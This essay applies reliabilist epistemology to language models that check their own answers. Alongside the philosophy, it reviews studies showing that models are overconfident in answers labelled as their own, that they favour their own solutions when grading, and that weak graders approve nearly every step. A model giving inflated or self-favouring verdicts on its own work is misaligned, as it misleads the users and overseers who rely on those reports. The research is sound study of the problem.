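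The theory does not require believers to know that their processes are reliable. Goldman's example is someone who had compelling evidence for a belief but has since forgotten the evidence. The belief is still justified, though the person can no longer defend it. Similarly, a model might multiply two numbers carefully and keep the result after the working has dropped out of its context. Not requiring knowledge of reliability also stops the sceptic's regress, because a reliable perception justifies a belief without a further belief about perception. Some reliabilists stop the regress earlier by rejecting its assumption that knowledge requires justified belief, as Olsson explains in a bibliography of the subject.

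Laurence BonJour thought that reliabilism made justification too easy. In his 1980 example, Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence for or against the claim that he has this power. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour denied that this belief is justified, even though it comes from a reliable process. A language model might be like Norman if its training had given it an accurate internal signal that an answer is right, but no information about that signal.

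Juan Comesaña responds to BonJour by adding that a justified belief must rest on evidence, which Norman lacks. A model that has recalculated 23 × 17 by squares has such evidence, while one that just prints "correct" may not. Jack Lyons requires that a belief not based on inference come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints. He thinks people imagine Norman's power as a recent accident. On Lyons's view, a signal that a model acquired in training is a better candidate for justifying beliefs than one that an engineer recently added.

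### How often an accepted answer is right

A system that checks itself has one process for producing answers and another for deciding which to accept. Let *b* be its base accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct before any check. Let *t* be the true-accept rate, the share of correct answers that the check passes, and *f* the false-accept rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then *bt* is the share of all answers that are correct and accepted, and (1 − *b*)*f* is the share that are wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

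P(correct | accepted) = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose the check accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 80% of the system's answers are correct before checking, an accepted answer is correct with probability 0.72/0.76, or about 95%. If only 20% are correct before checking, the probability is 0.18/0.34, or about 53%. The table shows the same calculation in whole numbers of answers.

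| | 1,000 easier questions | 1,000 harder questions | Both sets together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers accepted | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 95% | 53% | 82% |

The check is equally good in both cases, but on the harder questions it has four times as many wrong answers to catch. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *t*/*f*, which is 4.5 here. That raises the odds from 4:1 to 18:1 on an easier question, but only from 1:4 to about even on a harder one. For accepted answers to be equally trustworthy on both sets, the false-accept rate on the harder questions would have to fall from 20% to 1.25%, or one wrong answer in 80. Real checks may also get worse as questions get harder, so developers have to measure both rates.

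If *t* and *f* are equal, the check makes no difference, however strict it is. A grader that approves everything is the extreme case. It is perfectly reliable in Goldman's conditional sense, because its verdict is correct whenever the answer it receives is correct. On his theory, the verdict has only the justification the answer already had, so approval of a guess is no more justified than the guess itself.

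Counting how many of a check's verdicts are right can also be misleading. On the harder questions, the check accepts 180 correct answers and rejects 640 wrong ones, so 820 of its 1,000 verdicts are right, although nearly half of its approvals are mistakes. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a similar problem in medicine. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely reports the disease will usually be right, even if its output is almost unrelated to who is ill.

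Errors can also accumulate over a long piece of work. If a calculation has 20 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all 20 are right only about 36% of the time. Goldman's rules would still count the conclusion as justified, since each step is reliable. He replied that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people had formed without noticing this problem, and that a stricter theory might avoid it. Someone deciding whether to use the result needs to know how likely the whole calculation is to be right.

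### The generality problem

If the system receives equal numbers of easier and harder questions, 82% of its accepted answers are right. When it accepts an answer to an easier question, is the reliability of its process 95% or 82%? The pooled figure also depends on the mix of questions users ask. It would be 93% if nine in ten were easier and 61% if nine in ten were harder. It seems odd that a model's justification for believing that 23 × 17 = 391 could weaken because other users started asking harder questions.

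Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman anticipated it, and Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, made it a general objection. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. The process in her eyes and brain happened only once, so it has no success rate of its own. Only a type of process has one, and hers belongs to many types, including seeing, identifying trees and judging a tree by the shape of its leaves. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory can't determine whether Smith's belief is justified. Conee and Feldman require a solution to follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and avoid bringing in another standard under the name of reliability. The type "believing on good evidence" fails the last requirement,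 because it makes justification depend on the quality of the evidence.

The narrowest type of process includes only cases with exactly the same causes and the same resulting belief, and choosing it makes some badly formed beliefs count as justified. Conee and Feldman point out that any such process leading to a necessary truth is perfectly reliable, so a model that reached 391 by a superstition about lucky digits would be as well justified as one that had multiplied. The same problem arises for contingent beliefs. In another of their examples, Jones counts the notches on a leaf, divides by his "tree number", six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm, because he believes nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with that many notches, his narrow process never fails, but his belief is still silly.

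Some reliabilists classify processes the way people ordinarily do. Erik Olsson draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people naming an object tend to choose a middle level of description, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". In one of her studies, at least 530 of 540 responses agreed on the same middle-level word. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found that viewers largely agreed on which verbs described how the characters had reached them. Viewers also tended to think a belief was more justified when they thought the process behind it was more reliable. This is good evidence about how people judge other people, but "it checked its answer" is a natural description of both the 95% case and the 53% case. Conee and Feldman make the same complaint about "brief and hasty scanning", which is enough to see that there is a tree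 in the backyard but not to see how many leaves it has.

Others look to cognitive science. James Beebe would start with all the cases that use the same procedure and narrow them to the broadest group in which no further division makes a statistical difference. That rule would separate easier questions from harder ones, as it should. But Julien Dutant and Olsson object that the rule may not stop dividing at a useful point, because separating right answers from wrong ones among those accepted also makes a statistical difference. After that division, every process is either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

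Lyons proposes to define the type of process by its algorithm and the values of any variables that affect it in a lawlike way, as lighting affects vision. This suits machines well, because engineers can vary the number of digits in a multiplication and measure how the error rate changes. But anyone applying the proposal would need a reason to include the number of digits as a variable and exclude the digits themselves, or they would end up with the narrowest type again.

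A different response, from Comesaña, is that rival theories must solve this problem too, because they require a belief to be based on good evidence, and explaining what a belief is based on raises the same choice of types. Goldman later gave the example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry can see that her technique is reliable without being able to describe it in detail. Henry's judgment seems right as long as she keeps taking similar shots. If she moves back to the halfway line, he has to decide whether the 80% figure still applies. A user has to make the same kind of decision when a model that is good at short multiplications accepts an answer to a long one.

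A hospital can choose a class to suit its purpose by measuring the model on the dose calculations its wards actually request. The hospital can use the result to decide whether to rely on the model, but the result doesn't settle whether the model's own belief about a dose is justified, because justification is not supposed to depend on what the hospital wants to know.

### When a system has evidence that it errs

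A belief produced by a reliable process can still be unjustified if the believer has reason to distrust the process. Goldman describes a man called Jones whose parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that time are not real. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents but goes on believing his memories. The memories are genuine, and memory is reliable, but Goldman judges that Jones's beliefs are not justified. Philosophers call evidence like the parents' testimony a defeater. Goldman therefore added the condition that no other reliable process available to the believer would have led them to give up the belief. Jones could have thought through what his parents had told him, which would have led him to stop believing his memories.

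On this account, whether evidence of error gives a system reason to give up an answer depends on what the evidence shows. If 95% reliability is enough, a record showing that 5% of the system's accepted answers are wrong is no reason to give up a particular one. A record showing that 47% of its accepted answers to similar questions are wrong is a defeater, even if this answer happens to be right. So is a credible report that the tool it used has a bug, even if the report is false. A user who only asks "Are you sure?" gives the model very little information about its answer, so the model need not withdraw it.

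Goldman admits that "available" is vague. He has in mind recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies, not gathering more. A model therefore violates the condition if it ignores a failed test recorded earlier in its session, but it may still be justified if it could run one more test and doesn't.

Critics have found a harder problem, that one defeater can cancel another. Suppose a trusted colleague reports that a model's calculator is faulty, then explains that the fault was in a different calculator. The model should be able to trust the calculator's result again. But it could still reason from the first report alone, which would lead it to give up its belief, so Goldman's condition seems to count the belief as unjustified. Beddor prefers to say that a belief is justified if it rests on undefeated reasons, and explains what counts as a reason in terms of reliable processes.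 On this view, the second report cancels the first.

### Computational reliabilism and the user's trust

Scientists who use computer simulations have had a similar problem for decades, because nobody can follow every step. Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who does not know every part of it that affects whether its results are justified. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, explain that people lack access to the steps and cannot check them all. A person who understands a processor can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but not every step of a large simulation. If believing a result required justifying every step, scientists would not be justified in believing most simulation results.

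Durán and Formanek answer with computational reliabilism, a version of Goldman's theory for computers. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the process is reliable, and they look for signs of reliability outside the calculation. These include verification and validation, robustness tests, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the theory to machine learning and calls such signs reliability indicators. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises them as the technical robustness of the algorithm, its connection with established science, and the social processes through which communities accept its results. Measured true-accept and false-accept rates would fit among the technical indicators.

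This theory is about whether a system's user has reason to trust it, so it does not show that the system itself knows its outputs are correct. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines the theory in terms of an agent X using a computational process A. A's reliability gives X reasons to act on A's outputs, though further evidence could overturn those reasons. If X is a doctor and A is a dose calculator, the theory supports the doctor's trust in the calculator but leaves open whether the calculator knows anything.

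When a model runs code, it relies on an interpreter that it cannot follow step by step, much as a scientist relies on a simulation. It might have good reasons to trust the interpreter, such as its use by millions of programmers. But when a model grades its own answer, it is relying on itself, so any reasons it has to trust the grading would have to come from somewhere else.

Even for users, reliability may not be enough. Vandenburgh discusses a network trained to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different collections, and the network had learned to use differences between them, such as the amount of space above the patient's shoulders. He argues that even if such a network were accurate in practice, a doctor who relied on it might be right for the wrong reason and so not know that the patient was ill. He holds that knowledge also requires safety,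 meaning that the belief could not easily have been false.

### Whether a self-check gives reflective knowledge

Sosa defines animal knowledge as belief that is correct because of a competence, which he understands as a disposition to succeed reliably enough when one tries. This is close to what reliabilists describe, so the generality problem arises again, because a model may be competent at short multiplications but not at long ones. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt judgement about that belief, meaning a judgement that is itself correct because of a competence.

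A model that repeats a calculation does not automatically judge its own belief. If it checks 23 × 17 by working out 400 − 9, it makes a second judgement about numbers, which may give it better animal knowledge of the product. To judge its own belief, it would have to consider whether it was in a position to get the answer right. As Anneborg explains, Sosa divides competence into skill, shape and situation. A skilled driver may decide not to drive because she is tired or the road is icy. A model could likewise check whether it can multiply numbers of this size, whether the whole question is still in its context, and whether its calculator is working.

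The model's skill at making such judgements must also be the reason its judgement is right. A large gap between the true-accept and false-accept rates on the kind of question at hand is a better sign of this skill than a high share of correct approvals, because it shows that the check can separate right answers from wrong ones. A high share of correct approvals isn't enough, since a grader that approved every answer to the easier questions would be right 80% of the time only because 80% of those answers were correct.

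In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) conjecture that results passed only among machines amount to animal knowledge at most, because people cannot delegate the exercise of intellectual virtues to technology. If they are right, no improvement in a check's accuracy could give a machine reflective knowledge.

But a model's check could approve its answers to both 23 × 17 and a product of two ten-digit numbers, and the model could still present only the first as correct, because tests marked by people have shown that its approvals of long products are often wrong. The model would then be using evidence about its own competence to decide which of its beliefs to endorse. Unless reflection has to be conscious, as Anneborg suggests, it is hard to say what more Sosa's reflective knowledge would require.

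## How well language models judge their own answers

For several years, researchers have compared models' verdicts on their own answers with known solutions. Without such checks, no one would discover that a model's approvals of long products are often wrong. The results can seem to conflict, partly because a model can be good at judging its answers in one way and bad at it in another.

Suppose a model multiplies five pairs of numbers and gets three right. It states 99%, 98% and 97% confidence in the right answers, and 96% and 95% in the wrong ones. It ranks its answers perfectly, because it is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. It is still badly calibrated, since its confidence averages 97% but only 60% of its answers are right. A second model that gives the same answers with 60% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its confidence doesn't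 separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Neither model has caught an error, which would require rejecting a wrong product while accepting the right ones, and ideally finding the line where the working went wrong.

### Two early findings

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then asked them whether it was true. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the reply "True", which they called P(True). The results were encouraging, especially for larger models, and improved when a model saw several of its own attempts before judging one.

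Jie Huang and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked models to review and revise their reasoning without outside feedback on whether it was right. The models struggled to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse.

These findings are compatible. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right. If the model changes one in ten of its right answers to a wrong one during review, it loses eight, so it has to correct eight of the 20 wrong answers to keep the same score. A model could rank its answers accurately by how likely they are to be right and still lower its score by reviewing them, because it has to find better answers as well as identify doubtful ones.

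Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and many models now check their work as they go. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) searched the outputs of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". These appeared in 96% of outputs from Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. This method is crude, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything. According to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), later analyses suggest that most of these checks have little effect on the final answer.

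Researchers have also repeated the early tests on newer models. The most recent models in the experiments below are GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, all from before July 2026. Many of the detailed results come from open models that are now old or small, with at most 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Current models may do better.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example of the five multiplications has three right answers and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs to compare. The right answer has the higher confidence in all six, so the AUROC is 1. If the model had been 98.5% confident in one of its wrong answers, that answer would have ranked above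 two of the right ones, and the AUROC would have been 4/6, or about 0.67. Confidence unrelated to correctness gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, measured the AUROC of self-checks by five small open models on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge asks difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. Phalod scored each option by the probability the model assigned to its wording, averaged over its words or parts of words, and took the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. The same model then judged whether that answer was correct, and its confidence was the probability it gave to "True".

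The self-check requires a second run of the model, so it is useful only if it outperforms signals already available from the first run. Phalod compared it with two such signals. Both measure how far the chosen option's score stood out from the others, one using average scores and the other using total scores. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model | ARC: average score | ARC: total score | ARC: self-check | TruthfulQA: average score | TruthfulQA: total score | TruthfulQA: self-check |
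|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

The self-check beat both other signals for three of the five models on ARC-Challenge, but it did not beat the total score for any of them on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 means it was usually more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one, so a user would have done better to reverse its verdicts. The prompt's wording also mattered. When Phalod presented the self-check as an audit, the smaller Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA rose from 0.548 to 0.620.

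Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning in its answer but miss a fluent falsehood. This is plausible, since a model that has absorbed a misconception has no basis for rejecting it when checking its answer. But the two tests differ in many other ways, and Phalod does not claim to have shown that this is the cause.

The large gains on ARC-Challenge may also overstate how well these models would catch mistakes in answers they had written themselves, because Phalod used a scoring rule to choose their answers. DeepSeek's model scored only 27.8% on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options, so its answers were barely better than guesses. Even the larger Qwen model scored only 60%. Some of the mistakes that the self-checks caught may have come from the scoring rule, and the models might not have made them if asked the questions directly.

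A high AUROC is useful to a system that can decline to answer. When Phalod kept only the half of the larger Qwen model's ARC-Challenge answers in which its self-check was most confident, the error rate fell from 40% to 12%. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so it would be the same if the model halved them all. Phalod found that in some cases the self-check improved the ranking but worsened the calibration.

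### Stating calibrated confidence

To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. In each group, they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers and *n*ₘ is the number in group *m*. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It is about 95% confident in 60 of them, and 45 of those are right, so that group's accuracy is 75% and the gap is 20 percentage points. It is about 55% confident in the other 40, and 22 of those are right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

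In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They tested each model before and after the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. On average, this training and the chat format together raised accuracy by nearly five percentage points but also raised ECE by 0.158. The smallest Gemma model's accuracy rose from 49% to 58%, while its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Good calibration in a base model therefore does not carry over to the chatbots most people use.

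Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. Chat formats label each piece of text as the user's or the model's. The researchers put the same answer under each label and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They measured confidence by P(True), by a stated percentage, and by a choice of phrase from "very low" to "very high". When the answer was labelled as the model's own, average confidence was higher by 15.8, 18.1 and 26.8 percentage points respectively, and the ECE was higher by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261.

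The size of the effect varied widely. The larger Llama model's stated percentages rose by only 1.5 points, but those of the larger Qwen model rose by 35. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, was 7.6 points more confident by P(True) and 22.2 points more confident when choosing phrases. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answers.

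Here, an answer is the model's "own" if the chat format attributed it to the model. On MMLU, the experimenters presented each of the four options in turn as the model's reply, although the model would have chosen at most one. Its confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged between about 198% and 315% when the options were attributed to the model, and between 135% and 243% when they were attributed to the user.

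It may be reasonable for a model to have more confidence in its own answers, but this explains at most part of the result. If a model is right 80% of the time, the fact that it gave an answer is some evidence for that answer. This evidence was misleading in the MMLU experiment, because three-quarters of the answers attributed to the model were wrong. An overconfident model's calibration was therefore bound to get worse if its confidence rose across the board. But the effect also appeared when the researchers removed the list of options. Average confidence was then 7.5 to 19.6 points higher for answers in the model's position, and calibration was again worse. The effect also appeared on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers.

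Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer to it as if the user had written it. This reduces overconfidence without retraining, but it also shows that some of the confidence models normally state is unrelated to the answer's content. A uniform boost in confidence would damage calibration without changing how answers rank against each other, but the boost in this experiment was uneven. For some wrong answers, a model's confidence rose from almost zero when the answer was presented as the user's to as much as 60% when it was presented as the model's own.

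### Catching a wrong step in a proof

A confidence score for a whole answer does not show where a mistake is. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) tested whether models could find faulty steps in competition mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were given 80 recent problems, and the study kept 200 of their solutions, most of them proofs. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions, and judged 1,080 correct and 780 incorrect. They counted a step as incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake. Various models then graded the same steps.

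The table gives the percentages of correct steps (the true-accept rate) and incorrect steps (the false-accept rate) that five of these models accepted. The rates combine solutions by all three authors, so they don't measure self-grading. The last column applies the formula for accepted answers to these rates.

| Grader | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Share of accepted steps that are correct |
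|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% | 60% |

Llama 3.3 has a slightly higher true-accept rate than GPT-5, but only because it approves nearly everything. Since 58% of the steps were correct to begin with, its approval gives a user almost no information. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern across the weaker graders, which hardly ever rejected a correct step and missed most of the incorrect ones. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then asserted it in general. Seed-OSS-36B, a medium-sized open model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

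GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accepted correct steps more often in their own solutions than in other models'. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps, but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also missed errors most often in its own solutions. This suggests favouritism, although some of those errors may have been subtle, since GPT-5 also missed errors most often in Gemini's solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved most steps, whoever had written them. Only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout, so its approval was little evidence that its own proofs were correct.

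Rejecting a flawed proof is easier than finding the flaw. GPT-5 faulted at least one step in 94% of the flawed proofs, which counted as rejecting them, but when asked to name the first incorrect step, it was right for only 63%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 91% and 53%. The different wording of the requests explains part of the gap, since both models located the first error more often when they had to judge every step in turn. But a grader can also reject a flawed proof because it objects to a step that is fine, in which case its verdict on the proof is right by accident.

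More computation improved grading only when the grader used it to reason for longer. Pandit and colleagues scored each grader by the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of incorrect steps it rejected. This mean is low if either share is low. Llama 3.3 accepted 98% of correct steps but rejected only 10% of incorrect ones, so it scored 18, whereas the ordinary average would be 54. The open model gpt-oss-120B improved from 61 to 75 when it switched from low to high reasoning effort. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, because voting, like resampling, removes only random errors.

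GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also tended to grade more of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But this is a low standard, because a model that approved all of its own steps would grade as many correctly as it had written correctly.

### Whether another model checks better

Lu and colleagues compared models grading their own solutions with models grading others'. They used 37 open models and nine tests, including mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles and factual questions. Each grader saw a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about it in writing, and then replied "correct" or "incorrect".

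Verifier gain measures the benefit of checking. It is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the earlier example, the gain is 15 points on the easier questions (from 80% to 95%) and 33 points on the harder ones (from 20% to 53%). The check helps more on the harder questions, but its approval is less trustworthy there, because only 53% of the answers it accepts are right. That percentage matters more than the gain when deciding whether a system knows that an accepted answer is correct.

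Verifier gain is meant to predict how much a system improves by generating answers until the grader accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested this with 144 solver-grader pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and found that predicted and actual gains were closely related. The prediction can still be too high when a test mixes easy and hard questions. With equal numbers of the easier and harder questions above, a system that answers each question once accepts more answers to the easier ones, so 82% of its accepted answers are right. If it keeps trying until it has an accepted answer to every question, only 74% of its final answers are right, assuming the questions within each set are equally difficult.

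On average, models gained least from grading their own answers, somewhat more from a grader in the same family, and most from a grader in a different family. Models that were more accurate solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong ones from other families.

Similarity between models helps to explain this. Lu and colleagues converted solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how close two models' solutions were. Graders accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. The analysis left out self-grading, where the similarity is presumably greatest.

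A model may gain little from grading its own answers because it already corrected some mistakes while solving the problem, leaving fewer for a later check to catch. Lu and colleagues give this as a possible reason why the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from self-grading, so a small gain does not by itself show that a model is a poor judge. But the model has already missed the remaining mistakes once, and it may well miss them again. Reasoning training also made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even though it made them much better at solving problems and at judging answers from other model families.

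These comparisons all used models with 72 billion parameters or fewer, and the paper predates the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 results below. Its advice to use a checker that reasons differently from the solver is sensible, but the advantage may be larger or smaller for current models.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

Self-checking is useful only if judging an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds. In computation, some answers take less work to check than to find. For example, confirming that 17 × 23 = 391 is quicker than factoring 391. With facts, a person may recognise a name they could not recall. In matters of taste, people can admire a play they could not have written.

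The size of the gap varies by task. Lu and colleagues found that mathematics problems, Sudoku and logic puzzles benefited most from checking, and factual questions least. A model can check a finished Sudoku grid against the rules, but checking an answer to a biology question takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

To see how the gap arises for facts, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, one of which was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of these facts. The models learned to confirm a fact before they learned to produce it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

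The researchers then changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they answered yes for both the old one and the new one. A yes from such a model therefore does not show that it would reject an incompatible answer.

Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 using real facts, some much better documented than others. GPT 5.4 could give the score of an NBA game from around 2013 only 50% of the time. When the researchers proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If it checked its own answers equally well and withheld those it rejected, about 87% of the answers it gave would be right, compared with 50% without the check.

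But that figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the false scores. A model's own wrong score would be one it had already judged plausible, and plausible errors are harder to reject. For example, when the same study tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on the weekly American music chart, both were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting another random song from the top ten.

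Longer reasoning did not help the models recall more facts or judge them better overall. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. The smallest model in the GPT 5.4 family refused most requests for poorly documented facts, which was sensible because it could hardly ever produce them correctly. But it was less cautious when someone else proposed an answer.

### Training a model to check itself

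If models don't learn to check their own answers by learning to solve problems, developers could train them to do it directly. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They rewarded one version of each model for solving mathematics problems and another only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. They gave the second version equal numbers of right and wrong solutions so that it couldn't succeed by approving everything.

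Training the smallest model to solve problems did not improve its self-checking on the same kind of problem, while training it to self-check improved both abilities. All three models also judged solutions written by a DeepSeek model. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
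| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training to self-check has a large advantage for the smallest model and almost none for the largest. Chen and colleagues describe the difference between solving and checking as a persistent asymmetry, but these figures suggest that it may shrink as models grow. They also measure how well a model judges another model's solutions, which Lu and colleagues found easier than judging its own.

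Training models to check their own answers also made them competent at solving problems. Across six mathematics tests, the largest model averaged 38.4% when trained to check and 38.9% when trained to solve. The version trained to check wrote solutions about a quarter as long. Chen and colleagues think it had learned to tell when a solution needed checking and so wasted less effort on empty checks.

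So poor self-checking is not a fixed limitation of language models. But the models in this experiment learned to check themselves from outside feedback. A separate program compared each solution with a known answer and marked the model's verdict right or wrong. Developers can do this for competition mathematics because they have the answers. It is much harder for the questions on which users most need a reliable check, because nobody has an answer key for them.

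## Using a system's own answers to establish its reliability

Without an answer key, a model might try to measure its reliability by marking its past answers right or wrong and counting how many are right. But if it assumes those answers are correct, it will mark them all right, including any that are wrong, so the score won't show how reliable it is. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. Few think it works, but they disagree about why it fails.

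### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel introduced the best-known case in 2000, as an objection to reliabilism. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it is reliable and no other way to tell how much fuel is in the tank. In Barnett's version (*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, 2013), she reads the gauge once a day for ten days. The table compares her reasoning with that of a model that grades its own past answers.

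| Step | Roxanne | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source | The gauge reads "full" | The log shows that I answered 391 to 23 × 17 |
| Trust it | The tank is full | 23 × 17 is 391 |
| Compare the two | The gauge was right today | My answer was right |
| Repeat | The gauge was right on all ten days | All ten of my answers were right |
| Generalise | The gauge is reliable | I am reliable at multiplication |

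A reliabilist seems bound to approve every step of Roxanne's reasoning, because she sees the dial clearly, the gauge is in fact reliable, and deduction and induction are good ways to reason. The same goes for a model that is good at multiplication. Yet neither has tested anything. Roxanne would still have given the gauge ten out of ten if it had been stuck at "full", and a model that had wrongly answered 381 would have marked that answer correct.

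Titelbaum points out in *Tell Me You Love Me* that the problem does not depend on a long record. Suppose a model knows that its testing tool either works properly or always gives the wrong verdict, because an engineer may have swapped the labels "pass" and "fail". The model runs the tool once, reads "pass" and believes that its function works. It then infers that the tool was right, and therefore that nobody swapped the labels. The model has apparently established that the tool is reliable from a single verdict it had no reason to trust.

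Melchior, in *Easy knowledge, closure failure or skepticism*, also discusses inferences from a single output. For a model, the shortest would be:

1. 23 × 17 = 391.
2. I answered 391.
3. So my answer is correct.

A system that knows the product can use this deduction to come to know that its output is correct. The deduction is valid but useless as a check, because a model that believes the product is 381 can argue the same way for 381, and the conclusion never has more support than the first premise. In Melchior's example, someone reads 73 degrees on a thermometer, concludes that the temperature is 73, and infers that the landlord has not rigged it to give a false reading of 73. It seems that nobody could rule out tampering just by reading the thermometer.

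Peter Klein thinks such conclusions can be weaker than they appear. "It is not the case that the thermometer shows 73 and is wrong" is true whenever the temperature is 73, regardless of how the thermometer works. Melchior replies that "the thermometer shows 73, and that is true" is plainly about the thermometer's accuracy. But even this conclusion concerns only one reading. Similarly, a model that knows its answer to 23 × 17 is correct may still not know how often it multiplies correctly.

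### Cohen's principle

One remedy is to deny that Roxanne should have trusted the gauge. Stewart Cohen stated the underlying principle in 2002, that a source can give someone knowledge only if they know the source is reliable. Under this principle, a model could know from its own arithmetic that 23 × 17 is 391 only if it knew that its arithmetic was reliable.

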